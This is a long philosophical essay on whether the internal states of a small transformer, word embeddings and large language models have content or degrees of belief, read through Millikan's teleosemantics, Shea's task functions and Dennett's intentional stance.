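*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) gives a rough definition with two routes. By the direct route, an item has F as a proper function if it is a copy of earlier items, those items did F partly because of features it has inherited from them, and it exists because they did F. Hearts, for example, exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and reproduce. By the derived route, an item has F as a proper function if the device that produced it has that function and normally brings F about by producing such items.

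A mechanism need not perform its function often. *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (Millikan 1995) gives the example of the eyeblink reflex, which may shut the eye uselessly many times for every time it keeps something out. The rare successes explain why the reflex spread, so its function is to keep things out of the eye. An effect can also be regular without being a function. Clouds make rain, but they don't exist because earlier clouds made rain, and Millikan says they have no purpose. By the same reasoning, an exact duplicate of a person that formed by chance would have no proper functions.

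Pierre Jacob's *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* sets out Millikan's argument that carrying information cannot be a sign's function. A sign's function is one of its effects, whereas the information it carries depends on how it came about. A probe measures the information a network's state carries, so a high R² cannot by itself show that the state has content in Millikan's sense.

### The honeybee's dance

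A honeybee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggle dance. The length and angle of the waggle run vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and other bees follow the dance and fly to the place it indicates. The dancer is the producer of a representation and the bees that follow it are the consumers. Millikan holds that every representation stands between a producer and at least one consumer, and that selection or learning has shaped them to cooperate. In perception, both are usually parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the system that moves its limbs.

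The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains how Millikan derives a content from this arrangement. The consumers' function is to bring in nectar. Such consumers exist today because earlier ones' flights brought in nectar, and those flights succeeded because the nectar lay where the length and angle of the dance would lead a bee. A mapping rule pairs every possible dance with a location according to its length and angle. The content of a particular dance is that there is nectar at the paired location, for example a mile to the southeast.

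Suppose a bee performs that dance when the nectar is to the north. The rule still pairs the dance with the southeast, so the dance is false. It remains false even if the followers happen upon another patch of flowers on the way. They then bring in nectar, but not in what Millikan calls the Normal way, which is how past consumers succeeded on the occasions that kept the mechanism in existence. The bees also needed oxygen and gravity on those occasions, but several interpreters exclude these from the dance's content because both are present whether or not a bee is dancing.

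Millikan calls a representation directive if its function is to guide its users into making the world match it, as a desire does. A descriptive representation adapts its users to a condition that must hold if they are to succeed as designed. A bee's dance does both, since it shows other bees where the nectar is and sends them there, and Millikan calls it a pushmi-pullyu representation. Beliefs are purely descriptive. For example, Millikan's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet could help her stay dry, or help her work out whether Susan had returned it. An animal can use a purely descriptive representation only if it can combine that representation with a goal, which takes some capacity for inference.

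By this standard, the small transformer's posterior is more like a honeybee's dance than a belief, because the network has no separate goal for the posterior to combine with. Millikan could accept that the state has content and still deny that it is a belief.

### Layers as producers and consumers

In a transformer, the layers that compute a pattern of activations from the tokens are its producers, and the later layers that read it are its consumers. A middle layer consumes earlier patterns and produces later ones. The requirement that producers and consumers cooperate seems easy to meet, since training adjusts earlier and later layers together to lower a single loss.

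On Millikan's account, a number that no later layer has ever read, such as the spare posterior that an added circuit writes into the residual stream, has no consumer and represents nothing. If an experimenter instead disables the layers that read the posterior in a normal trained network, that posterior no longer has any effects and so loses the functional role of a credence. It still keeps its content on Millikan's account, much as the diseased heart keeps its function. In either case, decoding the number tells us little until we know what reads it or used to read it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that an emphasis on downstream consumers makes mechanistic analysis essential for understanding what language models represent.

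Training would have to be the source of the layers' functions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares training to artificial selection. Weights change under pressure to lower the loss, and the function of a configuration of weights is its part in lowering it. This comparison is loose on copying and selection, where Millikan's direct route has strict requirements. Natural selection works by copying some variants more than others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates which small change to each weight should lower the loss and makes that change, without any competition between variants or any reproduction.

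There are at least two ways around this. Justin Garson and David Papineau propose that a thing can acquire a function without being a copy of anything, if it persists in a population because of what it does, as some connections between neurons may. Weights that last through training because they lower the loss come closer to meeting that condition, although they hardly form a population of competitors. The other way is to use Millikan's derived proper functions. People keep copying training algorithms because the algorithms have produced good predictors, so producing good predictors is a proper function of the algorithms, and the trained layers inherit functions from it. This requires no selection among weights, but makes the layers' functions depend partly on what people wanted.

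Neither solution specifies when a network begins to represent anything. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can fix a state's content only where organised downstream use of that state already exists. An untrained transformer has later layers, but their weights are random and they do nothing useful with their inputs. In the Mess3 experiment, the fractal sharpened gradually, with no obvious point at which use became organised. The paper objects to using teleosemantics to explain how representation first arises, not to the theory's account of content in a working system.

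### Content for a sequence that training never included

There are over a billion possible sequences of thirty 1s and 0s, so a trained transformer can easily receive one it was not trained on, and the resulting activations may be new as well. Millikan faces the same problem with people, whose beliefs are often too unusual to have a history of their own. One of her examples is the belief that persimmons cure mumps.

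In *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Roloff explains Millikan's solution. A mechanism can have a relational function, which is to produce something that stands in a certain relation to whatever the mechanism encounters. On a particular occasion, it therefore has an adapted function, which is to produce one specific thing. That product has derived functions, which are the mechanism's functions that come after the product in the chain of effects. Roloff works through the example of the bee dance, and the same steps apply to the transformer.

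| Kind of function | Honeybee | Two-state transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Relational function of the producer | Perform a dance that corresponds to the nectar's location | Produce activations that correspond to the posterior for the sequence so far |
| Adapted function on one occasion | Perform the dance for southeast | Produce the activations for 0.68 |
| Derived function of the product | Send other bees southeast | Make later layers give a 1 a probability of 0.64 |
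| More distant derived function | Bring in nectar | Keep the loss low |

Garson concedes that derived functions solve the problem but finds them cumbersome and limited. A bee, he argues, can vary its dance to indicate new distances and directions, but it cannot represent communism. Roloff replies that the bee's system is narrow because its relational function is narrow. A person may have a mechanism whose function is to form a concept of whatever she has just encountered, whether democracy or a microwave oven.

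Whether a network's new state has content depends on how general a relation its training established. If the small transformer processes every sequence from its source by the same method, its activations after a new sequence have content in the same way as any others. If it had only memorised responses to familiar sequences, a new state would have no general relation from which to derive a function. A language model would need early layers with a much broader function, that of registering evidence about whatever proposition a prompt raises. Roloff's definition also requires that the mechanism produce the new state in something close to the Normal way, but does not define how close. The state produced by a nonsense string designed to disrupt the model might well fail this requirement.

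### What 0.68 means when the state is B

Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.68 to the next state being A, and the next state is B. It isn't obvious that the network has misrepresented anything. A bee dance that represents nectar as being to the southeast is either true or false, but a credence of 0.68 is neither. Tang argues in *Intentionality and Partial Belief* that Millikan's theory suits all-or-nothing belief and does not extend to credences. Tang wrote that the problem had received "scant attention", although Eric Schwitzgebel asked in 2009 what such theories should say about believing with 0.4 confidence that a cow is there.

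"Biosemantics", as Tang quotes it, identifies a belief's content with the condition that would be "normal for performance of the consumer's function". The later layers of the small transformer have the function of forecasting well, but no fact about the hidden state guarantees that they will. After a single 1, they give another 1 a probability of 0.64. Whichever state comes next, the loss is 0.44 if a 1 follows and 1.02 if a 0 follows. A 1 follows 30% of the time if the next state is B, and a 0 follows 20% of the time if it is A.

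A frequency does explain the later layers' success over many occasions. These layers turn a posterior of p into a forecast of 0.3 + 0.5p, which gives the lowest possible average loss if A comes next on a proportion p of the occasions when the network is in that state. So one proposal is that the state represents a frequency or chance, namely that A comes next on 68% of occasions like this one. On this proposal, the network has made no mistake when B turns up. It would be mistaken if the source had changed and now switched states half the time, because A would then come next on only half of those occasions.

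Tang rejects a version of this proposal on which a credence should match the objective probability of its proposition. One of Tang's examples, from Patrick Maher, is a coin that has either two heads or two tails. If we don't know which, our credence in heads should be 0.5, but the physical probability of heads is either 0 or 1. Similarly, the chance that the two-state source will next be in A is 0.9 if it was just in A and 0.1 if it was just in B, but never 0.68. Counting frequencies across many occasions avoids this difficulty, but the frequency may depend on which occasions we count. The best choice is probably all those on which the network has the same activations, since the later layers receive no other information.

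The more serious problem is that 0.68 becomes part of what the network represents, and is no longer its degree of confidence that A comes next. In Maher's coin example, we can have a credence of 0.5 in heads while being certain that the physical probability of heads is not 0.5. This makes it hard to accept the view of some philosophers, including Gilbert Harman and John Pollock, that we can replace talk of credences with talk of all-or-nothing beliefs about objective probability.

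Another proposal is that the state represents that A comes next, and 0.68 is the strength with which the network holds this content rather than part of the content. When B comes next, the content is false. But the same activations give B a strength of 0.32, so the network also weakly represents that B comes next, which is true.

Tang tests a simple version of this, on which the content of any credence above some threshold is the condition under which the consumer succeeds. This version treats credences of 0.7 and 0.8 alike, and it goes wrong when an animal sensibly acts on the less likely possibility. Suppose there is food either to the right or to the left, and food on the left would be three times as nourishing. An animal with a credence of 0.7 that the food is on the right does better on average by going left, since 0.3 × 3 is 0.9, which is more than 0.7. It then succeeds only if the food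 is on the left. At a credence of 0.8, it should go right, and it succeeds only if the food is on the right. The two credences have opposite success conditions, although they are supposed to have the same content.

One could instead take the content from states of near certainty and treat lower credences as weaker versions of them. Tang objects that some creatures may have hardly any such states. The small transformer has hardly any about the next state, because the source switches one time in ten, so no evidence can justify a probability above 0.9. One could also take the contents from a theory that already applies to credences, such as David Lewis's, which assigns credences and desires together to make sense of behaviour. Tang points out that such a theory would also cover full belief, making Millikan's unnecessary.

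A third possibility is to let correctness come in degrees. On the version of the Brier score given earlier, where 1 is perfect, a credence of 0.68 in A scores 0.90 if A comes next and 0.54 if B does. The network would be somewhat wrong in the first case and more wrong in the second. This suits later layers whose success is also a matter of degree. But it changes Millikan's theory, which pairs each representation with a condition that either holds or doesn't. It would also make a perfectly trained network partly wrong at every step, even in exactly the conditions it was trained for. And a score can't be calculated without first establishing by other means that the number is about A.

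The frequency proposal follows most directly from Millikan's method, and under it the number is not a degree of belief in A. A teleosemanticist who wants a credence has to get the degree from somewhere else, most likely from the state's functional role.

### Mallory on word embeddings

Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* applies Millikan's theory in detail to one algorithm for producing embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. An embedding is simpler than a posterior. Umeå University's notice of a 2023 talk by Mallory identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which Tomáš Mikolov introduced in 2013 and which has no attention layers or fine-tuning.

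In one common version of Word2Vec, training adjusts each word's vector until a simple output step can use it to predict nearby words. That output step is the natural candidate for the consumer. Mallory concludes that an embedding's descriptive content consists of facts about the contexts in which the word appears. The embedding of "Paris" would therefore describe the use of the word, not the city itself.

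Mallory also classes embeddings as pushmi-pullyu representations. Millikan's account of the bee dance suggests they might qualify because the vector feeds straight into a prediction without first combining with a separate goal, so differences in how two words occur lead to differences in what the output step does. Mallory says embeddings also meet Millikan's condition for iconic representation, because transformations between embeddings correspond to transformations between their contents. Bee dances meet it too, since a change in the angle of the waggle run corresponds to a change in the direction of the nectar.

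If Mallory is right, learned vectors can have content even if no animal uses them. But a Word2Vec embedding still falls short of a credence, because it stays fixed after training and a credence has to respond to new evidence. The facts the embedding describes are also facts about text. Whether the states of larger models are about anything beyond text depends on what their training selected for.

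### The frog, the fly and the hidden state

Even if we set degrees of belief aside, it is hard for teleosemantics to assign a state a single content. A frog shoots out its tongue when something small, dark and moving crosses its field of view. In the frog's natural surroundings, such things are often flies, and flies are food. The frog's visual state might therefore represent a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving.

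Millikan holds that the frog's visual state represents food, because the presence of food explains how shooting out their tongues fed frogs in the past. Critics reply that a fly is no good to a frog if it is infected or has a crow beside it, so the state should represent uninfected food with no crow nearby. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of representing these conditions only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and of crows, which it is not.

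Karen Neander argues that a frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value, so selection cannot have favoured it for doing so. On her view, the system's state represents something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet therefore makes no perceptual error, but a frog that snaps at an experimenter's hand because of brain damage does. Neander adds that the visual system responded to light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, to avoid the conclusion that the frog represents only the light reaching its eye.

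Neander's and Millikan's theories also seem to disagree about whether the small transformer's activations after a single 1 represent the last state, the next state or the next symbol. We cannot settle this by probing. Neander's theory is about perception, but if we extend it to the network, it favours the last state, which emitted the symbol and so helped to cause the activations. The next state and the next symbol come after them. Millikan's theory favours the next symbol, because getting its frequency right most directly keeps the loss low. In the Random-Random-XOR process, the network distinguishes situations that differ only in their later symbols, so the content her theory assigns would have to extend beyond the next symbol.

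Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, suggests accepting that some representations have several contents at once. The set of contents is limited, because most propositions meet none of the theory's conditions. Bergman argues that such a set can still set a standard of correctness, make sense of behaviour and pick out what a state carries information about, as we want content to do.

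For the small transformer, the choice makes no practical difference as long as the source stays the same. Suppose again that the source begins to switch states half the time, and that the network starts a new sequence and sees a 1. The probability that the last state was A is still 0.73, but the probability of another 1 has fallen from 0.64 to 0.55. The network's activations are the same as before, so they are accurate if they represent the last state and inaccurate if they represent the next symbol. If Bergman is right, there may be no further fact about whether the network has made a mistake.

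## Shea's account: task functions and the relations a system exploits

Millikan assigns content to the small transformer's state based on what the layers that read it were selected to do. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts with what a whole system achieves in its environment, then looks for internal states that explain how it does so. A rat gets back to food in a maze because it correctly represents its own position and the food's, and it goes astray when it misrepresents either. Shea wants a theory of content that makes sense of such explanations.

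### Task functions

An outcome is a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly and either the system's history has stabilised it or somebody designed the system to produce it. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. A mountain chickadee, for example, returns from many starting points to food it has hidden. Shea does not count a constantly self-shaking ball as robustly reaching the bottom of a crater, even if it gets there from many starting points, because the ball does not respond to any input.

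Natural selection, learning from feedback and survival can each stabilise an outcome. All three apply to the chickadee, because finding hidden food helped its ancestors to reproduce, rewarded its earlier searches and has kept it alive. Any one would be enough, although Shea's definition limits survival to organisms. Functions that come from design also count, but they depend on the designer's intentions, so Shea does not use them to explain where content ultimately comes from.

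Shea relies on learning more directly than Millikan often does. Millikan can derive a new state's function from the evolved function of the learning mechanism that produced it, but the function derived from a general-purpose mechanism may not be specific enough. If someone learns to recognise a loon's song, the learning mechanism's evolved function of finding patterns in sound does not settle whether the new state should track loons, one particular loon or a pattern of sound waves. Shea instead looks at which outcomes the feedback reinforced.

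The small transformer's task function is to forecast the next symbol with a low average loss. This outcome is modestly robust. The best forecast for another 1 is 0.64 both after a single 1 and after a 0 followed by two 1s, so a well-trained network has to reach the same output from different inputs. It also has to do well on average whichever state the source is in. Training stabilised this outcome, because the losses on earlier forecasts explain why the weights have their current values. Success here is a matter of degree, which Shea's account allows, since it covers learning from rewards that vary in amount, such as the quantity of juice a monkey receives.

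### Correlations that explain success

The simplest relation that a system can exploit is a correlation. An item's being in state F carries correlational information about another item's being in state G if

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

A correlation is exploitable only if it holds for the same underlying reason wherever the system relies on it. Suppose a shade of green is a sign of harmful bacteria on meat and, by coincidence, of a plant toxin on leaves. Someone who fell ill from green meat and then avoided green leaves would be right only by luck.

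The transformer's activations after a single 1 carry information about the last state, the next state and the next symbol. Given those activations, the probability of being A is above the prior of 0.5 for both states, and the probability that the next symbol is 1 is above its usual 0.55. All three correlations hold for a stable reason, namely the way the source works.

Shea narrows the candidates by requiring that a correlation explain, without relying on a further correlation, how the system performs its task function. The response of a frog's visual cells to small black things explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that small black things tend to be nutritious. The cells' correlation with nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so the cells represent those objects. Similarly, the correlation of the transformer's internal state with state A explains the low loss only if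 we add that A emits more 1s than B does, so the internal state represents something about the next symbol.

Shea also offers a rough test, which is to consider what would happen if one correlation were stronger and everything else stayed the same. The correlation that would improve performance most is the best candidate for content. If the small transformer's later layers went on turning a posterior of p into a forecast of 0.3 + 0.5p, these would be the average losses after a single 1:

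| What the internal state tracks | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The posterior, as in the trained network | 0.65 |
| The last hidden state, perfectly | 0.59 |
| The next hidden state, perfectly | 0.54 |
| The next symbol, perfectly | 0.27 |

The next symbol is easily the best candidate by this test. But the test may favour it too much, since any state in any predictor would be more useful if it tracked the thing being predicted. Shea guards against this by starting with a proposed algorithm that gives different jobs to different components. One of Shea's examples is a robot that moves along a line to a charging point. One component tracks the robot's position, another tracks the charger's location, and a third computes the distance between them, which sets the speed of the wheels. This assignment explains the robot's success better than one in which every component represents the distance to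 the charger.

The source's hidden state could be part of the content if the network worked it out as a separate step. The two-state source gives little reason to posit such a step, because the posterior is just the forecast on another scale. The Random-Random-XOR process gives a better reason, because forecasts of the next bit cannot explain why the network distinguishes situations that differ only in their later bits. Position in the three-step cycle could explain this, because it bears on a series of later forecasts. A long list of probabilities for future bits would also fit, but Shea prefers natural properties to elaborate constructions when explaining success.

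### Doing without consumers

Millikan's theory requires consumers of representations, but Shea doubts that brains divide clearly enough into producers and consumers. Signals pass forwards, backwards and sideways between brain areas, and an action usually depends on many representations at once. If each area only outputs another representation, we may also be unable to say what counts as success for that area without presupposing content. A transformer presents a similar problem because every later layer can read what an earlier one has added to the residual stream.

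Shea agrees that later processing must use a state, but he holds that the state's role in explaining the whole system's success determines its content, and that how the state arises matters as well as what it leads to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* attributes an emphasis on downstream consumers to him, which is true only in a weak sense. His account makes it easier to assign contents in a tangled network if researchers can work out which algorithm the network is running.

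### Structure that a system can use

Some systems exploit relations among their own states. Shea says that there is a structural correspondence when a mapping f from internal states v to things in the world preserves a relation, so that for any two states

V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ))

Here V is a relation between the internal states and H is a relation between the things they map to. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus are an example. Each fires when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to activate one another. When the rat is at rest, the cells can fire in a sequence that matches a route it is about to take. Current evidence suggests that rats use these sequences to plan. If they do so by picking the shortest sequence, as Shea supposes, they are using activation between cells as a stand-in for distance between places.

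Correspondences are easy to find. Vervet monkeys have different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so one can define a relation among the calls that mirrors height. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and never compare them, so the calls do not represent height. Shea counts a correspondence as exploitable only if the system's processing is sensitive to the internal relation and the external relation matters to the system's task. The correspondence must also help explain how the system performs that task.

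A decodable geometry can fail to be useful for the system's task, or the system's components can fail to be sensitive to it. Baker and colleagues describe a rat whose brain encodes the texture of a maze's walls in a linearly decodable form. This does not help the rat find food, though it might become useful if the rat had to climb out. In the Random-Random-XOR experiment, the problem would be sensitivity, because the geometry appeared in combined activations that no component receives. Individual layers may well use parts of it, but that would have to be shown separately.

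The network may not use the fractal that Shai and colleagues found in Mess3. It could turn each activation into a good forecast without ever comparing it with the activation for a different sequence, just as vervets respond to each call without comparing calls. It would then be exploiting a correlation for each activation, and only the experimenters would be using the fractal. Attention does compare activations at different positions in the same sequence, so a transformer could exploit some relations between them. To show that it does, experimenters would have to change those relations and observe the effect, because the shape of the plot isn't evidence of this.

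### Language models and the structure of text

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies Shea's conditions to much larger networks. Language models' activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves, and their activations for places and events partly mirror geography and chronological order. Williams argues that these correspondences do not show that the models represent colours, places or times, because such correspondences are so common. A mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues, described in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, strengthens this worry by showing that the number of chance correlations between activations and outside properties grows with model size. When the researchers corrected for this, many apparent similarities between different models' representations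 disappeared.

Williams divides exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means the internal relation affects later processing. If neurons differed slightly in colour, those differences might happen to mirror something in the world, but nothing in the brain would respond to them. There is some evidence of causal sensitivity in language models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that adding a vector extracted while a model was naming Poland's capital could make it name another country's capital, such as Beijing for China. The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

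Success relevance means that the model does better at its task because the internal structure matches the external one. This is hard to establish for a model that has only processed text. Words for similar colours occur in similar contexts, so an internal arrangement that mirrors the colours may help only because it mirrors how people use the words. The real colours would then play no part in explaining the model's success.

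What counts as success also depends on the task. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anyone had heard. A model that continued "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be wrong about geography but right about what people were likely to write. On Williams's reading of Shea, that answer is a failure if training rewarded the model for truthful answers, and a success if the model was trained only to predict text. But even a pure text predictor could represent real capitals if it worked out the facts as a step towards predicting what people would write.

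Williams proposes an experiment to find out. Nigeria's capital is Abuja, but writers may mention Lagos alongside Nigeria more often. An experimenter could adjust a model's activations to fit the true pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the most common pairs in text instead, and compare the effects on the model's success. Chen and colleagues have done part of this. When they pushed activations away from the correct latitude and longitude, two language models became much worse at naming the country that a city was in. But both models were trained only to predict text, and Williams objects that Chen and colleagues scored them on geographical truth. They also didn't try the rival adjustment based on patterns in text.

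In the two-state example, the hidden states stand for the world and the symbols stand for text. The same experiment would be impossible with this example, because improving the match with the probability of the next hidden state automatically improves the match with the probability of the next symbol. An experimenter can vary the two matches separately only with a source like Random-Random-XOR, where improving one does not necessarily improve the other.

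### Swampman and the network made by chance

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of him. This Swampman would talk and act just like Davidson but would have no evolutionary past. According to *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023), this is the most threatening objection to theories that base content on history, because those theories must deny that Swampman represents anything.

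For a machine counterpart, suppose a fault fills a file with random numbers that happen to match every weight of the trained two-state transformer. After a single 1, the new network gives another 1 a probability of 0.64, as the trained one does. Probes work equally well on both networks and interventions have the same effects, so a functional-role account would have to treat them alike.

Shea accepts that Swampman has no content at first, because nothing he does yet counts as success or failure. If lightning created two monkeys, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them, neither would be making a mistake at first. But the first monkey would soon feed itself and its reaching would be reinforced, so it would acquire task functions and its internal states would acquire content. Shea's account therefore requires only a short individual history, whereas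 a theory that relies solely on evolution would deny content to Swampman even after a long life.

The chance-built network might take much longer to acquire a task function. If its weights never change, it learns nothing from its forecasts, and it is not an organism whose survival could give it functions. It could therefore forecast accurately for years without representing anything. It would acquire a task function if someone trained it further, or perhaps if people kept and copied it because it forecast well, since Shea counts cultural transmission as a form of selection. But restricting survival-based functions to organisms is open to question, because Shea also describes a robot, assembled by an earthquake, that acquires a function by recharging its own batteries. If recharging is enough, it is hard to see why staying in use because of good forecasts should not be.

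Millikan and others reply to the original Swampman case that science groups things together when they are alike for a reason. Swampman is like us only by luck, so our feeling that he has representations is no guide to what representation is. *What really lives in the swamp?* accepts this reply but uses the case differently. Neuroscientists disable part of an animal's brain to find out whether the animal needs it for some task. In the same way, we can imagine a system without its history. If our explanations of its behaviour still work equally well, they don't depend on that history.

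This argument is strong as far as mechanism goes, because the internal state explains the forecast in exactly the same way in both networks. Shea answers that we also want to explain success, which the chance-built network lacks. Its loss can be measured as easily as the trained network's, but nothing in its past makes low loss the right standard, so an experimenter could just as well reward it for bad forecasts.

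Hundertmark argues that dropping history altogether creates its own problems. On Timothy Schroeder's theory, for instance, whatever produces a representation must be disposed to correct it when it is wrong. If this disposition must hold in actual circumstances, a blindfolded person's visual states could lose their content. If it must hold only in standard circumstances, something has to determine which circumstances are standard, and Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is design or past selection. The same question arises for the chance-built network, since no source of symbols is the one it is supposed to predict.

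### Copied, merged and edited networks

On Shea's definitions, an exact copy of the trained transformer plausibly shares its task function, because a system can have a function as a member of a lineage, and the copy has its weights only because training stabilised them in the original. The copy and the chance-built network would then differ in content despite having identical weights, and no one could tell them apart by examining their weights or activations.

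Engineers can also merge two trained networks, for example by averaging their weights. If the merged network does what both parents did, and in the same way, it plausibly inherits their task functions. But it may also have an ability that neither parent had and that no feedback has stabilised. Until further training or selection stabilises that ability, it would be a task function only if the engineers had designed the network to have it.

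Suppose instead that someone edits the trained network by hand so that its state after a single 1 encodes 0.40 rather than 0.68. The next forecast gets worse, and Shea can explain the failure by saying that the network misrepresents its source. The same edit to the chance-built network would change its forecasts without making them mistaken. If the editor wanted bad forecasts, the trained network would gain a designed function that conflicted with its old one. Shea accepts such conflicts, since a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical brain stimulation also acquires a function that conflicts with those evolution gave it.

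### From content to belief

Even when a state meets Shea's conditions, it does not readily count as a degree of belief. When the network is in the state that encodes 0.68 or the one that encodes 0.78, another 1 is more likely than its usual 0.55, so both states might represent that a 1 comes next. Shea allows a range of internal states to correspond to a range of external ones, as the number of rings in a tree corresponds to its age. But the obvious thing outside the network for 0.68 to correspond to is a frequency, such as a 1 following on 64% of similar occasions. The number is then part of what the state represents, as it was on the frequency reading of Millikan, and not a measure of the network's confidence.

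Shea offers the theory as an account of what Shea calls subpersonal representations, such as those that guide a reaching arm, and not as an account of belief. It sets aside contents that depend on consciousness, on what justifies a person's beliefs, on giving reasons to others, or on a sentence-like structure. Shea expects beliefs and desires to need a different theory, perhaps more than one. The book opens with a remark by the philosopher Martin Davies that "huffing and puffing with correlation and function" might explain simpler states but is unlikely to work for beliefs.

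The small transformer fits within these limits because it neither justifies its forecasts nor discusses them with anyone. One of its states could therefore represent the next symbol without being a belief about it. Language models fit less well because they produce sentences and give people reasons for their answers. If the content of some of their states depends on these exchanges with people, those states are closer to beliefs than anything in the small transformer. However, we cannot use Shea's theory to work out what they are about.

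## Dennett's intentional stance and later interpretationism

Whereas Shea assigns contents to states inside a system, interpretationists consider the behaviour of the whole system, and hold that to have beliefs is to be well interpreted as having them. Dennett gives the best-known version in *True Believers* (1981). He holds that a system is a true believer if we can predict its behaviour reliably, in a great many cases, by treating it as a rational agent.

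### Three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we reason from its materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designers meant it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips, but the prediction fails if the clock can't work as designed, for example because it is full of liquid helium. From the intentional stance, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to pursue its goals.

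The first rule for ascribing beliefs is to attribute to a system every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie, and that explanation will involve many true beliefs. We start by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lower our expectations where we have to. The starting assumption is related to the charity that radical interpreters extend to their subjects.

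To show what the intentional stance adds, Dennett imagines a Martian who predicts everything from physics. A human who has overheard a phone call predicts that a man will drive home with a bottle of wine. The Martian can predict this only by calculating every movement, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles from the house. His physics is perfect, but he misses a pattern. In *The intentional stance*, the human's success looks like magic to anyone who lacks the intentional strategy.

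### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains when a pattern of this kind is real. A bit map is a complete record of some data, item by item, and the data contain a pattern if some other description of them is more efficient than the bit map. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, give the example of a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One could predict the grid by updating every cell, but tracking the glider as a five-cell shape that moves one cell diagonally every four steps takes much less computation. On this view, beliefs are patterns in behaviour, as gliders are patterns in the grid.

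In *True Believers*, Dennett treats whether the intentional strategy works on something as an objective matter. Astrology is also a strategy for predicting people, but it fails however sincerely anyone adopts it. Because Dennett emphasizes prediction, some readers take him to be a fictionalist, for whom beliefs are useful inventions. He encouraged this reading by once calling his view instrumentalism. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Dennett came to regard the word as "a tactical error" and said he had always been a sort of realist. Dennett does reject the idea that a belief must be a particular inner state that a scientist could find the way a doctor finds a virus.

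Other critics call him a behaviourist. Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne did so in "Dennett's Logical Behaviorism", one of 14 essays that Dennett (1994) replied to in *Get Real*. The label has some basis, since for him whether a system has beliefs depends on its behaviour. But a plain behaviourist translates each belief into dispositions to behave in certain ways, whereas Dennett ascribes many beliefs and desires together, and no single belief implies any particular act. He also expects us to look for internal states that we can interpret as representations once the intentional strategy works on something. A decoded posterior could therefore help to explain why the strategy works on a network, but finding one is not the test of whether the network has beliefs.

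### What a degree of belief has to predict

Dennett's criterion extends naturally to credences. Degrees of belief make a description longer, so they have to improve its predictions enough to justify the added length. In Frank Ramsey's example of a traveller, if we say only that he believes a road is the right one, we can predict that he will take it, but we need his credence to predict how far he will walk to ask for directions.

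The same criterion limits how precise a credence can be. Credences of 0.68 and 0.70 predict different choices only for detours that cost between 3.0 and 3.2 units. If the traveller's choices are not regular enough to show that difference, there is no fact about which of the two credences he has. Dennett warns that language can force such precision on us. If you order baked beans and the waiter asks how many, you may have to name a number, though you had no such exact desire before. A person or language model that answers "68%" when asked for a probability may likewise be giving a precision that nothing else in its behaviour supports.

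An interpreter taking the intentional stance can assign degrees of belief to the small two-state transformer without a probe. After a single 1, a rational forecaster who knew the source would have credences about the last state, the next state and the next symbol, so an interpretationist does not have to choose among them as Millikan and Neander do. Attributing degrees also improves predictions of the network's outputs. A yes-or-no interpreter would attribute the same belief, that state A comes next, after the sequences 1, 01 and 11, even though the network's forecasts for another 1 are 0.64, 0.55 and 0.69 respectively.

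However, the design stance already predicts all of this. The network forecasts the next symbol by applying Bayes' rule to the four probabilities that define the source. Saying that it also believes things about the source and wants to forecast well adds no predictions, and both descriptions fail where a real network departs from Bayes' rule. Dennett similarly denies that a lectern is a believer, because saying that it believes it is in the best possible place and wants to stay there tells us nothing new about what it will do. He is more willing to attribute beliefs to thermostats and clams, so perhaps the small transformer is a believer of a very modest kind. But if the intentional description has to predict more than the alternatives do, this network has no credences.

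### Names that nobody has used before

No short design-stance description predicts what a large language model will say. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald judge explanations by whether they predict accurately, cover a wide range of circumstances and make predictions easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to fall does badly on range, because we cannot say independently when the apple wants to fall. If we tell a language model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask it to describe Lu, it may say that Lu does research, holds office hours and reads French. The training data and the weights explain this answer, but nobody could derive it from them in practice. It is far easier to derive by supposing that the model believes what we told it and has some general beliefs about French history professors.

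This kind of explanation can still work when the model makes some things up. If the model claims without evidence that Lu teaches at Harvard, ascribing that belief to it may still let us predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. If the model constantly contradicted itself about Lu, the ascription would be too poor a predictor to be worth keeping. If it did so on every subject, interpretationists would deny that it had any beliefs.

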